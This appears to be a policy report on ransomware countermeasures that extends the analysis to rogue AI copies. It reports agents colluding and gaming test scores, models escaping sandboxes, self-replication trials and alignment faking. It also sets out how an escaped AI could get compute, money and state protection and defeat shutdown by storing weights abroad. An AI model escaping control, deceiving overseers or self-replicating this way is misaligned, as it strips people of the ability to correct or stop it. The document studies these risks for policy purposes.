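*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, the fourth report in the Pharos series, gives a practical way to measure the harm an action does to criminals. It grades the action on severity (how badly it hurts them), scope (how much of the trade it reaches), longevity and reversibility (how long the effect lasts and whether the criminals can undo it), and signalling value (what others learn from it). It also separates effects on one gang from effects on ransomware as a whole.

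Smeets and colleagues illustrate it with four cases, including REvil and LockBit. The assessments below apply their four points to the evidence on those two gangs, but are not the grades Smeets and colleagues gave.

| Point | Police action and sanctions against LockBit | Russia's arrests of REvil members |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: payments fell 79% in the second half of 2024 | High for those imprisoned, low for a gang already offline |
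| Scope | Mostly one gang, since many affiliates moved to others | One gang |
| Longevity and reversibility | LockBit came back in early 2026, then declined again | Years in custody, but the talks behind the arrests soon ended |
| Signalling value | Affiliates saw that LockBit could not keep their secrets | Other gangs saw that Russia might arrest them |

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used the victims listed on leak sites to assess five types of police intervention against ransomware groups. Nearly half of the interventions led the targeted group to stop operating, and the study found little sign that the activity moved elsewhere. But Mandiant found that Qilin and Akira grew to fill the gap left by LockBit, ALPHV and other gangs, and that a record number of victims were listed in 2025.

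Both findings can be true. An intervention may end one group without many of its attacks shifting directly to another, while new people take up hacking for other reasons. Recorded Future saw fewer open advertisements from established gangs after May 2024, but counted at least 21 new programs recruiting affiliates. Displacement is also hard to identify from leak sites, because affiliates who change gangs don't leave their names there.

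The number of police operations is a poor guide to their effect. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its tracker of countermeasures, including an operation against the KillSec gang. Smeets and colleagues designed their framework partly to keep governments from mistaking this kind of publicity for impact.

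An action could do well on all four points without changing what the host state does. There is much less evidence that these actions change governments' behavior than that they damage gangs. Russia arrested REvil's members once, using American information, and may have moved against Cryptex sooner because of the Western seizures. Cambodia declined to renew one payment company's license. These were single decisions, and Russia continued to leave Conti's leaders alone. If Russia's policy had changed lastingly, its police would keep arresting hackers without foreign pressure, including some who were useful to the intelligence services.

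Damage to a gang can still indirectly affect whether the host state keeps protecting it. A gang that has lost its servers, affiliates and income has less to offer, so the state gives up less by arresting its members. REvil was in that position when the FSB arrested members of the gang. Exposure can also have the opposite effect. After Evil Corp was exposed, its leaders came to rely more on their protector, and they are still free.

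## Runaway AI copies: what has happened and what they need from a host

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an AI model had kept a copy of itself running outside its developer's control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between kinds of incident that news reports tend to treat as the same. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the limits their developers set. A full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

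No AI copy has been confirmed to have escaped, so there is no confirmed case of a government helping one. This lack of cases is weak evidence about what governments would do, because a government that found a copy and kept it running would be unlikely to announce it.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators over a thousand transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

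OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so the finer details may be wrong.

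OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they weren't unauthorized AI instances. The activity wound down after many of their runs ended. But they cooperated on a large scale without permission, and some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others.

Claude models also entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude is a limitation, though it's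 hard to see how people could have read that many transcripts.

Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. If the owners of the computers didn't notice, the government of the country they are in probably wouldn't either. A host state could therefore truthfully say it didn't know an AI was active on its territory, at least until the developer warned it.

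In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's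 *Managing frontier AI risk*.

In all of these cases the developer or tester could end the run. None of the agents needed a government's protection, and none is known to have sought it.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an earlier case from a December 2025 study, in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its testing confines and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is one way a rogue AI could pay for its computers.

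There is also a rumor that the agents in the Hugging Face attack left instructions around the internet that make other AI models copy those instructions. It comes from a live interview on September 16 in which the American politician Andrew Yang passed on the opinion of an unnamed head of an AI laboratory. OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company published research on September 25 showing that such self-copying instructions are possible, but it had observed them only in simulations and saw no real-world effect. Even if the rumor were true, a government couldn't shelter the instructions by protecting a data center, because they would be text that relies on models other people are running.

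### How well models can copy themselves

METR had described the danger in 2024 in its rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that threat model as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

AISI then split the problem into parts it could test with its benchmark, RepliBench: obtaining computers and money, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that none of seven leading models could do every part. They were good at obtaining compute, for instance through the websites of companies that rent it out, but had trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines. One model from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance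 of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But AISI scored each task separately, and a model that can do every step individually may still fail to combine them.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran trials in which they told each AI agent to break into a second machine, copy a model onto it and start that model running. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

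| Model doing the copying | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

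The last column is recalculated from the published counts to include trials in which a model declined to take part. Some models declined often, and Air and colleagues left those trials out. Their rate is a better guide to what a model could do if it tried, while the lower, recalculated rate is closer to what happens when somebody just asks.

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. But the Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves. Their own weights stay on their developers' servers, so a Claude model trying to escape would first have to get hold of them. The target machines were also easy to break into, since each had a single known type of flaw and no added defenses.

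The open-weight models copied themselves, and their copies could repeat the attack. In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next reached India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help. The researchers had prepared the machines, so a real spread would be slower and less certain. Still, requests for police assistance between governments take far longer, and each new copy is in a different host state.

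Two studies have tested whether models would try to copy themselves unprompted. In a 2025 study cited by Air and colleagues, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable group of computers. In a 2024 study, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers when told that they would be replaced. Researchers set up both situations, so the results are better evidence that the behavior is possible than of how common it would be. Meanwhile, OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes releases depend on a model's ability to replicate, and Anthropic has dropped that ability from the list of those that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards.

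### Copies that need no data center

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that within months a useful copy may no longer need expensive chips. They tested small models on cheap household devices.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two main experiments. In the first, researchers divided Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android TV boxes. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly. In the second, the researchers built a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told a model to spread across it. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The small models could do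 many of the steps but failed to complete the whole sequence.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. One result suggests that copies could also learn from each other. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later.

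Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that the researchers had explicitly told the models to spread, and that the target machines required no password. In his view the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't support its headline. This is a fair objection to the claim that such spread is imminent, but it is weaker against the finding that the hardware is sufficient, because real TV boxes ran the model.

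Zhou and Freeman think such an AI would spread slowly, with the number of devices doubling every few days, but would be hard to remove. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow from eight to over a million in 51 days (17 doublings), unless the AI ran out of insecure devices first.

A small model running on computers in a million homes would have no host state in the sense that a ransomware gang in Moscow does. Any one government could remove only the copies on its own territory, and probably not all of those. Most governments would be unable to stop the model, even if they wanted to.

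### What it costs to run a copy

A larger model still needs powerful hardware. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters, on two H100s, Nvidia data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running one copy for a month, or about 730 hours, uses about 1,460 chip-hours, so each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds about $1,460 to the monthly bill. Rental prices vary widely. The figures below assume $3 per chip-hour, a round number chosen as an example, not a quoted price.

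| Model size | Chips | Monthly rent at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 122 billion parameters | 2 | $4,380 |
| 5 trillion parameters | About 82 | About $180,000 |

The second row is a rough extrapolation that multiplies the number of chips by 41. Nolan writes that some of the leading companies' models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, about 41 times as many as Qwen3.5-122B. A model that size might need more or fewer chips depending on how its weights are stored.

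A host state with its own chips would mostly pay for electricity. Assuming that each chip and its share of the cooling use one kilowatt, and that power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the smaller model would cost $146 a month.

Christina Chapman's laptop farm brought in about $470,000 a month, enough to rent chips for about 100 copies of the smaller model. One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take over a third of that income. Evil Corp made an average of $30 million a year, which would have paid for about 570 copies of the smaller model. These comparisons leave out the cost of earning and laundering the money, which could be high for an AI. But a rogue AI could probably pay for a handful of copies of the smaller model through fairly minor crime, or even by working under a false name, as North Korea's remote programmers do.

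An AI could also steal its computing power. A hijacked chip costs the thief nothing, but the copy lasts only until the owner notices.

### What a host state can supply or withhold

| Need | Could a state supply it? | Could a state withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if it has a copy | Rarely, once copies exist elsewhere |
| Chips | Yes, from data centers it controls | Yes in data centers at home, but not abroad |
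| Power | Yes | Yes for a data center, hardly for household devices |
| Money | Yes | Partly, since it can freeze bank accounts but not every cryptocurrency |
| Legal cover | Yes | Yes |

The weights are the hardest thing to take away from a runaway AI. In some of the Palisade trials, the agent found that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying it from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. No host state can withhold weights that are already public. With a secret model, there may at first be only one stolen or escaped copy, so a government that seized the server early enough might get all of it.

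Whoever controls a data center can cut off both its chips and its power, so a host state has far more control over a large model than over a small one. A model that needs 82 chips in one place depends on the building's owner, and on officials who could order the owner to shut it down. It can't move to TV boxes without becoming a much weaker model.

Money is easier to find without a host state's help. A rogue AI could hold bitcoin and rent chips from a company that does little to check its customers. The state's help would matter more if rental companies started checking customers carefully, because the AI would then have money that it couldn't spend on compute.

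Legal cover means that the authorities refuse foreign requests to seize the servers and leave their operators alone. A private bulletproof host such as Aeza can provide some of this protection, but only while the local police let it stay in business. Legal cover would also help with a weakness of the models in AISI's tests, which could obtain computers but had trouble keeping them. A copy is much easier to keep running in a country where nobody with the power to switch it off is trying to do so.

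## Why a government might protect an unauthorized AI

A government might give a runaway model chips, power and legal cover to gain its labor. Few writers have examined why a state would do this. The closest treatment is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional scenario that branches off from the AI forecast *AI 2027*. Many countries in the scenario make it a crime to pay or help rogue AIs, but some "simply embrace the enhanced labor force".

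The scenario also has about 100,000 rogue AIs running worldwide by November 2026, but nobody had publicly confirmed even one by early December. It offers ideas about motives but little evidence for them, so the arguments for and against each motive are mostly inferred from the hacker cases.

### Intelligence and cyberattacks

Evil Corp spied on NATO countries for Russian intelligence, and Conti broke into an American military contractor's network. A rogue AI that was good at hacking could do similar work and search far more stolen material than a gang's staff could read.

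In the Rogue Replication scenario, about a fifth of the rogue AIs work on cyberwarfare. Governments launch them with state resources, partly because an AI can hide which country it came from. In the terms used for hackers, these AIs start out in state service, since the government picks the model and its task. If an AI stops following orders and the government leaves it running, the government is then sheltering it.

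A government that wants an AI's hacking skill can run its own hacking model instead of sheltering a rogue one. Skilled hackers are scarce, which is presumably one reason the FSB recruited criminals, but a state can copy a skilled model. Officials can also read the logs of a model in their own data center and switch it off. A rogue AI would be worth the extra trouble only if it were much better than the state's own models, or if the state wanted someone else to take the blame.

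### Income

North Korea protects its hackers mainly because they bring in money, including just over $2 billion in 2025. A rogue AI could also bring in money by paying its host rent for chips. If the host charged the example price of $3 per chip-hour, a copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model running on 82 chips would pay about $2.2 million a year and use about $72,000 of electricity.

The chips cost much more than the power. *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of one Chinese data center at $6.4 billion. The center has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so it cost roughly $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the AI would have to pay rent for about three years to cover the cost of its hardware. The host would need more than 900 such AIs to match what North Korea stole in 2025.

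A lawful customer would pay the same rent for chips as an unauthorized AI, but without bringing foreign pressure, so income is a weak motive for a country that can find lawful customers. The motive is stronger where sanctions keep those customers away, or if the AI pays well above the market price for a host that asks no questions. The AI could also share stolen money with the state, which might be worth far more than rent but would make the state a partner in the thefts.

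### A better model than the state's own

The FSB used criminal cases to find talented people. A runaway model could likewise give a government abilities that it had not managed to develop itself. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 American companies have developed every model at the frontier of capabilities, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

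A shortage of AI chips is a large part of the reason a government might protect an unauthorized AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a November 2026 report estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The shortage will probably last, because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that Huawei can get only in limited amounts inside China. Epoch AI calculates that even if smuggling brought Huawei ten times that amount, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028.

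Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Horinger alone could in principle run nearly 1,000 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model, if engineers adapted the model to Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total compute at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A country with too few chips to develop the best model could therefore still have plenty to run an escaped one.

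But governments can also download a good model for free. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. An estimate scaled up from the smaller model in the Palisade trials suggests that running Kimi-K3 would take about 46 H100s, which would rent for roughly $100,000 a month.

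Four months may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch AI's index, the lag is closer to eight months. Even then, an escaped copy of a leading model would lose most of its advantage within a year unless it could improve itself. The motive is strongest for a secret model that is far ahead of anything the public can use.

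### Why not seize the weights?

If an escaped model is valuable enough to protect, the government that finds it could instead copy the weights, shut down the escaped copy and run the model under its own control. It would gain the model's abilities without having to tolerate an AI that nobody controls.

In the Rogue Replication scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for memory-intensive work and realizes that a very capable AI may be using its machines. The provider, or one of its employees, then extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. In the scenario, the authorities would probably have confiscated the AI without compensation if the provider had reported it.

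There are four reasons a government might still leave the AI running:

- **Assets:** a working rogue AI may have passwords to hacked networks and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. If it stores these in another country, seizing the server would not capture them.
- **Missing pieces:** the AI may have split its weights between several countries, as Zhou and Freeman split a small model between TV boxes. A government that seized only one part would have nothing it could run, though a model spread out like this would also be slow.
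- **Skill:** the seized model might refuse to work for the state or do the work badly on purpose. Retraining it takes engineers, whom a poor country may not have.
- **Blame:** once the government runs the model itself, it is directly responsible for what the model does.

A government can also copy a rogue AI's weights and shelter the original, because copying the weights doesn't stop the original from running. Whether the original is worth sheltering depends on how much it adds to a copy that the state already controls. For a country with its own AI industry, it usually adds very little, and it would continue to attract complaints from abroad. Such a country would most likely copy the weights in secret, shut down the original, and accept thanks for its cooperation. It would then have an unauthorized AI instance without sheltering a rogue AI, and foreign governments would struggle to find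 out.

The objection is mostly right. Long-term sheltering is less likely than the hacker cases alone suggest, because a government might be able to copy an AI's capabilities and then shut it down, whereas Russia could not copy Conti's skills and then arrest Stern.

### Deniability

Working through criminals helps Russia deny responsibility for attacks. A rogue AI might make denial even easier, because it could really be acting alone, and the host could blame whoever built it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that copy themselves and keep running after their owner believes it has shut them down. It notes that their actions are still attributable to the organization that first deployed them. If a runaway American model attacked a bank from a Russian data center, Moscow could tell the victim to complain to the American developer.

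A host state can claim ignorance only until somebody tells it where the AI is running. After that, other governments can blame it for failing to act. An AI can also leave better evidence than a gang does. The leaked chats of the ransomware gang Conti had gaps, but an AI agent's transcript may record every instruction it received, so an official who gave it targets could be exposed if anyone copied the logs.

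### Bargaining value

Russia may have arrested REvil's members to improve its position over Ukraine, and it has traded imprisoned Americans for its own hackers. A government that held an escaped model might expect to get even more in exchange for it, because the developer would want its most valuable secret back and the developer's government would want to keep the model away from rivals.

An escaped model is harder to trade than a prisoner because the government that returns it can keep a copy. That government can't prove it has deleted every copy, so the other side has less reason to make a deal. The model also loses value quickly as open-weight models catch up. A state would have to trade it within months, whereas Seleznev was still worth exchanging after ten years in an American prison.

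The state could more convincingly offer to end the attacks in return for concessions, because victims can see whether they have stopped. That gives it a reason to let the AI run for a while and then shut it down, much as it might delay arresting a hacker until the right moment.

### Officials paid in private

The FSB officer Tsaregorodtsev took $1.7 million from a group of card thieves. At the example prices, that would rent the chips to run one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model for about nine months. An AI with an income could therefore afford a similar bribe, and could pay it in cryptocurrency without meeting the official.

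The official may get a better offer from someone else. Somebody with access to the server, like the cloud provider in the scenario, could sell the weights, perhaps to several buyers. An AI also has no relatives to vouch for it, unlike Evil Corp's leader, whose father-in-law protected him.

Tsaregorodtsev failed to free the hackers who had paid him, which shows another weakness of bribery. A corrupt officer might keep local investigators away from a data center, but could do little if foreign leaders raised the matter with the president. Bribery is more likely to delay the discovery of a rogue AI than to protect one that everybody knows about.

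### Distrust of the accuser

Russia and the United States distrusted each other when they discussed hackers. The Americans thought their requests had helped the FSB find recruits, and in 2021 the Kremlin denied having received any recent requests.

The distrust could be worse with AI. If the United States warned China about a runaway model, it might ask China to inspect or switch off part of a strategically important data center. Chinese officials could suspect that the Americans wanted to learn what was running there or to interrupt a lawful project. That suspicion would have some basis, since *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, discusses states sabotaging their rivals' AI projects. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept"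 in AI, and Beijing could use the same words to reject an American request.

Still, the host can check the accusation without taking the accuser's word or letting foreign inspectors in. If it had an internet address and a description of the model, its own engineers could look at the server. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a September 2026 agreement that could provide a way to send such a warning. The channel may not survive a crisis, since the American-Russian channel on ransomware lasted less than a year. Distrust can explain why a government would be slow to act, but it is a poor excuse once the government has had time to check for itself.

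### The belief that an AI has rights

No government in these cases protected hackers because it thought they had a right to hack. The closest precedent is Irish-American fundraising for the Irish Republican Army, which had some public sympathy and which the United States long allowed. A similar movement might form in support of AI. In the Rogue Replication scenario, a fifth of people believe by early 2027 that AIs should have legal rights, and a few million human activists campaign for them.

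Current law offers such a movement little support. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) surveys existing laws and policies on AI and finds that they almost universally treat AI systems as objects. When one "goes rogue", the legal question is still which person or company is responsible for the harm.

Believing in AI rights would give a government a better reason to save a model than to give it chips and an internet connection. Russia can imprison its citizens even though they have rights. Similarly, a government could stop running the AI and store its weights instead of deleting them, which would end the attacks.

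### A copy that the state cannot find

Outsiders can mistake a government's inability to act against a hacker gang or an unauthorized AI for a choice to tolerate it. An AI may also be harder to find than a gang, since two of the companies whose systems Claude models entered did not notice.

Shutting down an unauthorized AI could also be hard. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off, although Donald Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that once copies have spread between organizations, no one has the authority to shut them all down.

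In the Rogue Replication scenario, governments could remove every rogue AI only by closing most data centers, which would cost too much. A state that left the AIs running for this reason would be tolerating them rather than really sheltering them. It could act, but would have judged the remedy worse than the harm, much as police leave some crimes uninvestigated because they have too few detectives.

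A government's excuse that it is unable to stop an unauthorized AI is weakest when the model is very large. A copy running on about 82 chips in one building uses a lot of power, and the building's owner has some record of who is paying. If a foreign government supplies the address and the copy is still running there a month later, the excuse is hard to believe.

### The danger to the host

Harm inside Russia is one of the better predictors of when the state stops protecting criminals, as the Lurk and Aeza cases suggest. A rogue AI could do more damage than a gang, and the host government would have less control over it.

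*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents could undermine the government, break its laws, or move abroad, and the police cannot jail them. The argument is theoretical, and it gives too little weight to the host's physical control of the hardware. Officials can cut the power to an AI in their own data center, although this helps only if the AI has no other copies.

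Officials may underestimate the danger of protecting an unauthorized AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which is about American defense, argues that military planners think about hostile states and human groups but overlook the threat of an AI acting on its own. Or officials may see the danger and accept it. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, they might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

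A government that fears falling behind has a stronger reason to seize a model than to leave it alone. It wants the model's abilities, and it is more likely to control a copy that its own engineers have installed. Seizure reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the copy could still escape or deceive its new owners.

### "Always under human control"

China's declared position is against sheltering a rogue AI. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always be under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of Xi's September talks with Trump, in which Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety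 cooperation* (2026).

Taken literally, the principle forbids leaving a rogue AI to run by itself. Chinese officials could still seize a copy of a foreign company's model without violating the principle, because a model they operate is under human control.

The hacker cases give little reason to rely on governments' general promises. Russia joined the 2015 UN agreement on cyberattacks launched from a state's own territory, then did not act against ransomware gangs. China voted to send North Korean workers home but still hosted many of them years later. To keep its promise, each state would have had to make an effort, or upset someone useful to it, for the sake of foreigners.

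The promise about AI is more believable because keeping it suits the Chinese government. North Korean programmers do little harm to the Communist Party, but an uncontrolled AI might threaten it. The government's own interest already predicts its behavior, though, so the promise adds only a little. It may be most useful to foreign diplomats, who can quote it if a runaway copy of an AI turns up in China.

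The newest pledge is even less useful for predicting how a government would behave. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the American treasury secretary's account of what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen. A runaway model earning money under a false name makes no military decisions, so the pledge would not cover it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. A rule requiring data centers to report unexplained customers, or an office with orders to answer foreign warnings, would be much more informative.

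### Three invented states

The protection rule shows how these motives combine. Suppose a developer tells a government that a runaway copy of its 5-trillion-parameter model is running in a local data center, and gives the address. The three governments in the table are invented, and their scores are guesses on the same 0-to-5 scale used for Conti and Cryptex.

| Term | Sanctioned nuclear power | Poor state with cheap electricity | Leading AI power |
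|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Money | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bargaining value | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total reasons to protect** | **8** | **6** | **2** |
| Chance of blame × cost of foreign pressure | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Harm at home | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Risk of losing control | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total reasons to stop** | **5.6** | **7** | **9.4** |
| **Result if the state cannot seize the model** | Protection holds | Protection ends | Protection ends |
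| Reasons to protect that a seized copy would not supply | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Result if the state can seize the model** | Protection ends | Protection ends | Protection ends |

The sanctioned nuclear power has little trade left to lose and can use a skilled hacker, so it protects the AI if it can't seize the weights. If it can seize them, its own copy does most of the hacking and is just as useful for bargaining. The original then adds only 1 point for service and 1 for money, mostly through the passwords and wallets it has already collected. The government would stop protecting it even without foreign pressure, because the other reasons to stop total 4 points, against 2 for continuing.

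Deniability could change that result. If the state wanted only attacks that nobody could trace to it, a seized copy would be no substitute, and the AI's service would count in full. If deniability also cut the chance of blame to 0.4, the totals would be 5 for protecting the AI and 4.8 for stopping it, so the state would have slightly more reason to protect it.

The poor state gets 3 for money, assuming few lawful customers want its data center. Without engineers to retrain a seized model, it can't easily replace the AI's rent, but it could lock the weights away and still use them as a bargaining chip. That leaves 4 points in favor of protection. Because the state depends on foreign loans and trade, the cost of pressure is at its maximum, and it would protect the AI only if the chance of blame were below 0.2. Such a state might quietly take the rent until the developer's warning arrived, and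 then give the AI up.

The leading AI power has almost no reason to shelter a rogue AI, because it has good models of its own and many computers that the AI could damage or spread to. If the AI belonged to a foreign rival, the leading power's intelligence services would want to study its weights, but they would need only a copy to do so.

A large runaway model would be most likely to turn up in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the country had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it counted, while China had 15% and all other countries combined had about 10%.

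## Could a host state hold an AI to the bargain?

A Russian hacker who breaks the rule against attacking Russian targets risks prison, as happened to the Lurk group. Hackers have less power over the officials who protect them, but they can report one who takes a bribe and does nothing, as the customers of the FSB officer Tsaregorodtsev did. Protection lasts partly because each side can hurt the other. A deal between a government and a rogue AI would need similar threats, but much of what the Russian state can do to a hacker would not work on an AI.

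### What the state can threaten

| Hold on a hacker | Closest hold on an AI | How the AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Cutting off its electricity or chips | Run copies abroad |
| Family in the country | None, unless the AI values its other copies | Keep those copies abroad |
| Homes, cars and businesses | Freezing its accounts | Hold bitcoin and store the keys abroad |
| Confinement to friendly countries | Blocking its network access | Send out a copy before the block |
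| No equivalent in the hacker cases | Deleting its weights | Store a copy abroad |

Family and confinement are probably the hardest forms of leverage to replace. Evil Corp's founder worked with several relatives, whom the Russian state could have pressured. Hackers whom the United States has charged risk arrest when they travel abroad, so many of them stay within reach of the Russian police. An AI may have nobody it wants to protect. It can also leave quickly. In the Palisade trial, a model copied itself across four countries in under three hours.

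Deletion is the easiest threat for the AI to defeat, though it sounds like the harshest. One copy of the weights on a disk in another country is enough to survive it, and storing that copy requires no chips. The AI would also need a human helper or a second running copy to start the stored one.

Cutting off chips or power works better because it reduces what the AI can do now. If an AI runs ten copies and nine are in the host's data centers, the host can stop nine-tenths of its work. If only one is there, the AI would lose a tenth and may accept that loss and break the deal.

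The loss also depends on how soon the AI could find other chips. A model that runs on two chips could probably rent replacements easily. A company is more likely to want to know who the customer is if asked for 80 or more in one place. The host's hold is therefore strongest when the model is large, chips are scarce and other countries are hostile. The American indictments made Evil Corp's leaders similarly dependent on Russia, because they risked arrest abroad.

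### Could an AI promise to spare targets at home?

Ransomware developers can program their software not to attack targets in their home country, and a host state could try to enforce a similar rule by blocking connections from the AI's servers to domestic computers. But the AI could get around the block by attacking through a machine in another country. The block also would not affect copies of the AI running elsewhere, so the state would have to rely on the AI's promise that those copies would not attack domestic targets.

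A host state would have little basis for judging whether an AI will keep its word. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article on conflict between people and AIs, describes two examples of deception. CICERO, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, beat the average human player partly by forming alliances and then breaking them. Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with unwanted goals, and the model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its tests.

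Neither example is a good guide to how an ordinary model would treat a promise, since Diplomacy rewards betrayal and Anthropic had set out to make a deceptive model. But they do show that good behavior during a trial period would be weak evidence that an AI would keep its promises. In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein wrote that nobody knew how to audit a finished AI to see what goals it would pursue.

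An AI that meant to keep its promise could also break it by mistake. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems in 2026 had instructions describing a simulation. An AI that made a similar mistake about which systems were real, or which country they were in, could attack the host's own hospitals.

It is also unclear which copies a promise would bind. Salib and Goldstein treat copies as a single actor if they have identical goals and can coordinate. A rogue AI's copies might stop meeting those conditions, since somebody could retrain one of them or copies in hiding could lose contact with the rest. The government might then have the same trouble as anyone dealing with a ransomware gang that has limited control over its affiliates.

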